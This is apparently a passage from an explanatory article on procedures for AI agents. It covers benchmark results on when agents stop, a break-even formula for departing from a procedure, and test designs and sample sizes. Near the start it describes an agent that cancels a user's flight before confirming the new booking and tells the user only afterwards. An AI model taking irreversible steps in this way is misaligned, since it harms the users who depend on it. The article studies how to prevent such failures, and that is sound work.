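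The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Some stopped too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel the flight, find that it couldn't make the new booking, and only then tell the user.

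The procedure should have the agent confirm that the new seat is available before it cancels the old one. A rule to "ask if anything is unclear" would not have helped, because nothing was unclear until the agent had cancelled the flight. Like a pilot at a set point on the approach to landing, the agent has to check while it can still turn back. For the hospital booking, it should check just before payment.

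The table gives invented wording for the hospital SOP, with the evidence for each part.

| Part of the SOP | Example | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The notice comes first so that the patient can refuse before paying | Untested in an SOP, though training on people's reasons helped models with exceptions |
| Precondition | Use these steps only for adult patients | Untested alone, but part of a rewriting that raised correct answers from 61% to 83% |
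| Expected result | After you choose a time, the consent notice appears | One phone agent completed 18 tasks instead of 21 without similar checks |
| Branch | IF urology is not in the list, THEN search the app for it | Small gains in a household game, possibly due to chance |
| Requirement or advice | You MUST show the notice. You SHOULD use the front-page button | Hardly any effect from the words alone |
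| Rule to stop | Before paying, ask the patient about any new fee or change of doctor | Untested as a written rule |

Companies should also use departures from the SOP to improve it. Degani and Wiener wanted airlines to give pilots a formal, non-punitive way to report problems with procedures and to guarantee them a reply. If an agent's logs show that it keeps leaving the SOP at the same step, somebody should find out why. The step may need a new branch, or the agent may be making the same mistake each time.

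### When flexibility pays

Permission to depart helps with cases that the SOP did not anticipate but can do harm in ordinary ones. The balance depends on three quantities. Let m be the share of cases that are unanticipated, r the agent's success rate in those cases when it may depart, and f the share of ordinary cases that it spoils by departing needlessly. Suppose that strict following fails every unanticipated case, and that all errors cost the same. Permission then gains mr successes per case, on average, and loses (1 − m)f. It pays when:

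mr > (1 − m)f, or m > f/(r + f)

For example, if r is 0.60 and f is 0.04, the threshold is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%, so the agent should have permission to depart from the procedure if more than one case in 16 is unanticipated. If strict following still succeeds in some unanticipated cases, permission to depart helps less, and r in the formula becomes the difference between the two success rates. If strict following succeeds in 30% of those cases, the threshold rises to about 12%.

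Errors seldom cost the same. An agent that sticks to an outdated SOP may simply fail to make an appointment, while one that improvises may pay for the wrong one. Let a bad departure cost k times as much as a failure from strict following, whether the departure was needless or was a failed attempt to deal with a real problem. The average cost is m with strict following and k[m(1 − r) + (1 − m)f] with permission to depart. Permission pays when:

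m > kf / (1 − k(1 − r) + kf)

This holds only if k(1 − r) is less than 1. Otherwise, the losses from failed attempts in unanticipated cases equal or exceed the savings from successful ones. In the table, r is fixed at 0.60.

| Cost of a bad departure, compared with a strict failure | Threshold if f is 4% | Threshold if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| The same | 6.25% | 1.6% |
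| 1.5 times | 13% | 3.6% |
| Twice | 29% | 9.1% |
| 2.5 times or more | Never pays | Never pays |

An agent's freedom to depart from the procedure should depend on how much harm a mistake at that step could do. An agent that opens the wrong menu loses a few seconds, so it can be free to look for another route. A wrong payment could easily cost more than 2.5 times as much as a missed booking, so the agent should not improvise at the payment step, even if unexpected payment screens are common.

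Asking the user is often better than either choice. Suppose the agent notices and asks about 60% of unanticipated cases, asks needlessly in 4% of ordinary ones, and each question is a tenth as bad as a failure. If the user's answer always solves the problem, asking is better than strictly following the procedure when more than about 0.7% of cases are unanticipated. But a user who gets too many questions may start to approve everything without reading, which would make asking much less useful.

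The best policy also changes as the SOP improves. Each new branch covers a situation the SOP had not anticipated, which reduces m. A new SOP may therefore need to allow more departures than one that has had a year of corrections.

### A test with four conditions

Degani and Wiener recommended testing important procedures in a simulator with ordinary line pilots, because managers who write procedures around a table can miss problems. For the same reason, developers should test an SOP on the model that will use it, which may not be the model that helped write it. They should repeat the test when the model changes.

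A useful test compares four conditions. The examples use the five-step Night Light task on a phone where the menu for setting the hours is called "Turn on automatically".

| Condition | What the agent receives besides the request | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | Nothing | How well the agent does unaided |
| Fitting procedure | Five steps that match the phone | How much the SOP helps, and how often the agent departs needlessly |
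| Unrelated text | Text as long as the SOP, with no instructions | Whether extra text changes the result by itself |
| One false assumption | The same five steps, but with a "Schedule" menu that does not exist | Whether the agent notices the problem and deals with it |

Changing only the SOP, not the phone, keeps the task equally hard in all four conditions. But some assumptions can become false only if the app changes, as when a hospital moves a department. The developer then has to rerun the no-procedure condition on the changed app, or the app's extra difficulty will look like harm from the SOP.

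Each run needs three separate scores. The first is for the outcome, including any unwanted side effects. If the agent sets the right hours for Night Light but the phone now shares the user's location, the run should not get full marks.

The second score is adherence. The developer should also calculate it for runs without the procedure, since an agent may do most of the steps anyway. If adherence and outcomes are the same with and without the procedure, the procedure probably has little effect.

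The third score is justified departure. A departure is justified if the step's assumption was false, the agent had evidence of this, and its alternative broke no binding rule. The developer should count how often the agent departed when it needed to and how often it departed unnecessarily. The outcome shouldn't affect this score. Otherwise an agent that guesses and gets lucky would score higher than one that makes a reasonable attempt and fails. Degani and Wiener saw the same unfairness in how people judge pilots.

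The test can also supply figures for the break-even formula. The developer runs the fitting and false-assumption conditions twice, once allowing the agent to depart from the SOP and once telling it to follow the SOP strictly. The success rate when departures are allowed and an assumption is false gives r. The drop in success rate caused by allowing departures when the SOP fits gives f. The remaining quantity, m, has to come from logs of real use, because the developer decides how many test cases contain a false assumption.

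### How many runs the test needs

The developer should run each condition many times from the same starting state, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on the same task. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time without an SOP, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 80%. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is about:

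n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

That makes 1,160 runs for the four conditions. Comparing the fitting SOP with each of the other three conditions, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, requires about 390 runs per condition.

Smaller effects need far more runs. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 runs per condition, and detecting a drop from 90% to 86%, the size of the needless harm in the break-even example, takes about 1,030. A test with 25 runs per condition could reliably detect a rise from 70% only if the new rate were close to 100%. Several of the phone-agent systems have been compared on about 25 tasks, so differences of a few tasks between them are weak evidence.

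Ten runs of the same task also give less information than ten runs of different tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.3, ten runs of that task are equivalent to about 2.7 independent runs. Using the same tasks in every condition makes up for some of this loss, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. But 290 runs of the Night Light task would still show only how the agent handles that task, so the developer should spread the runs over as many tasks and false assumptions as possible.
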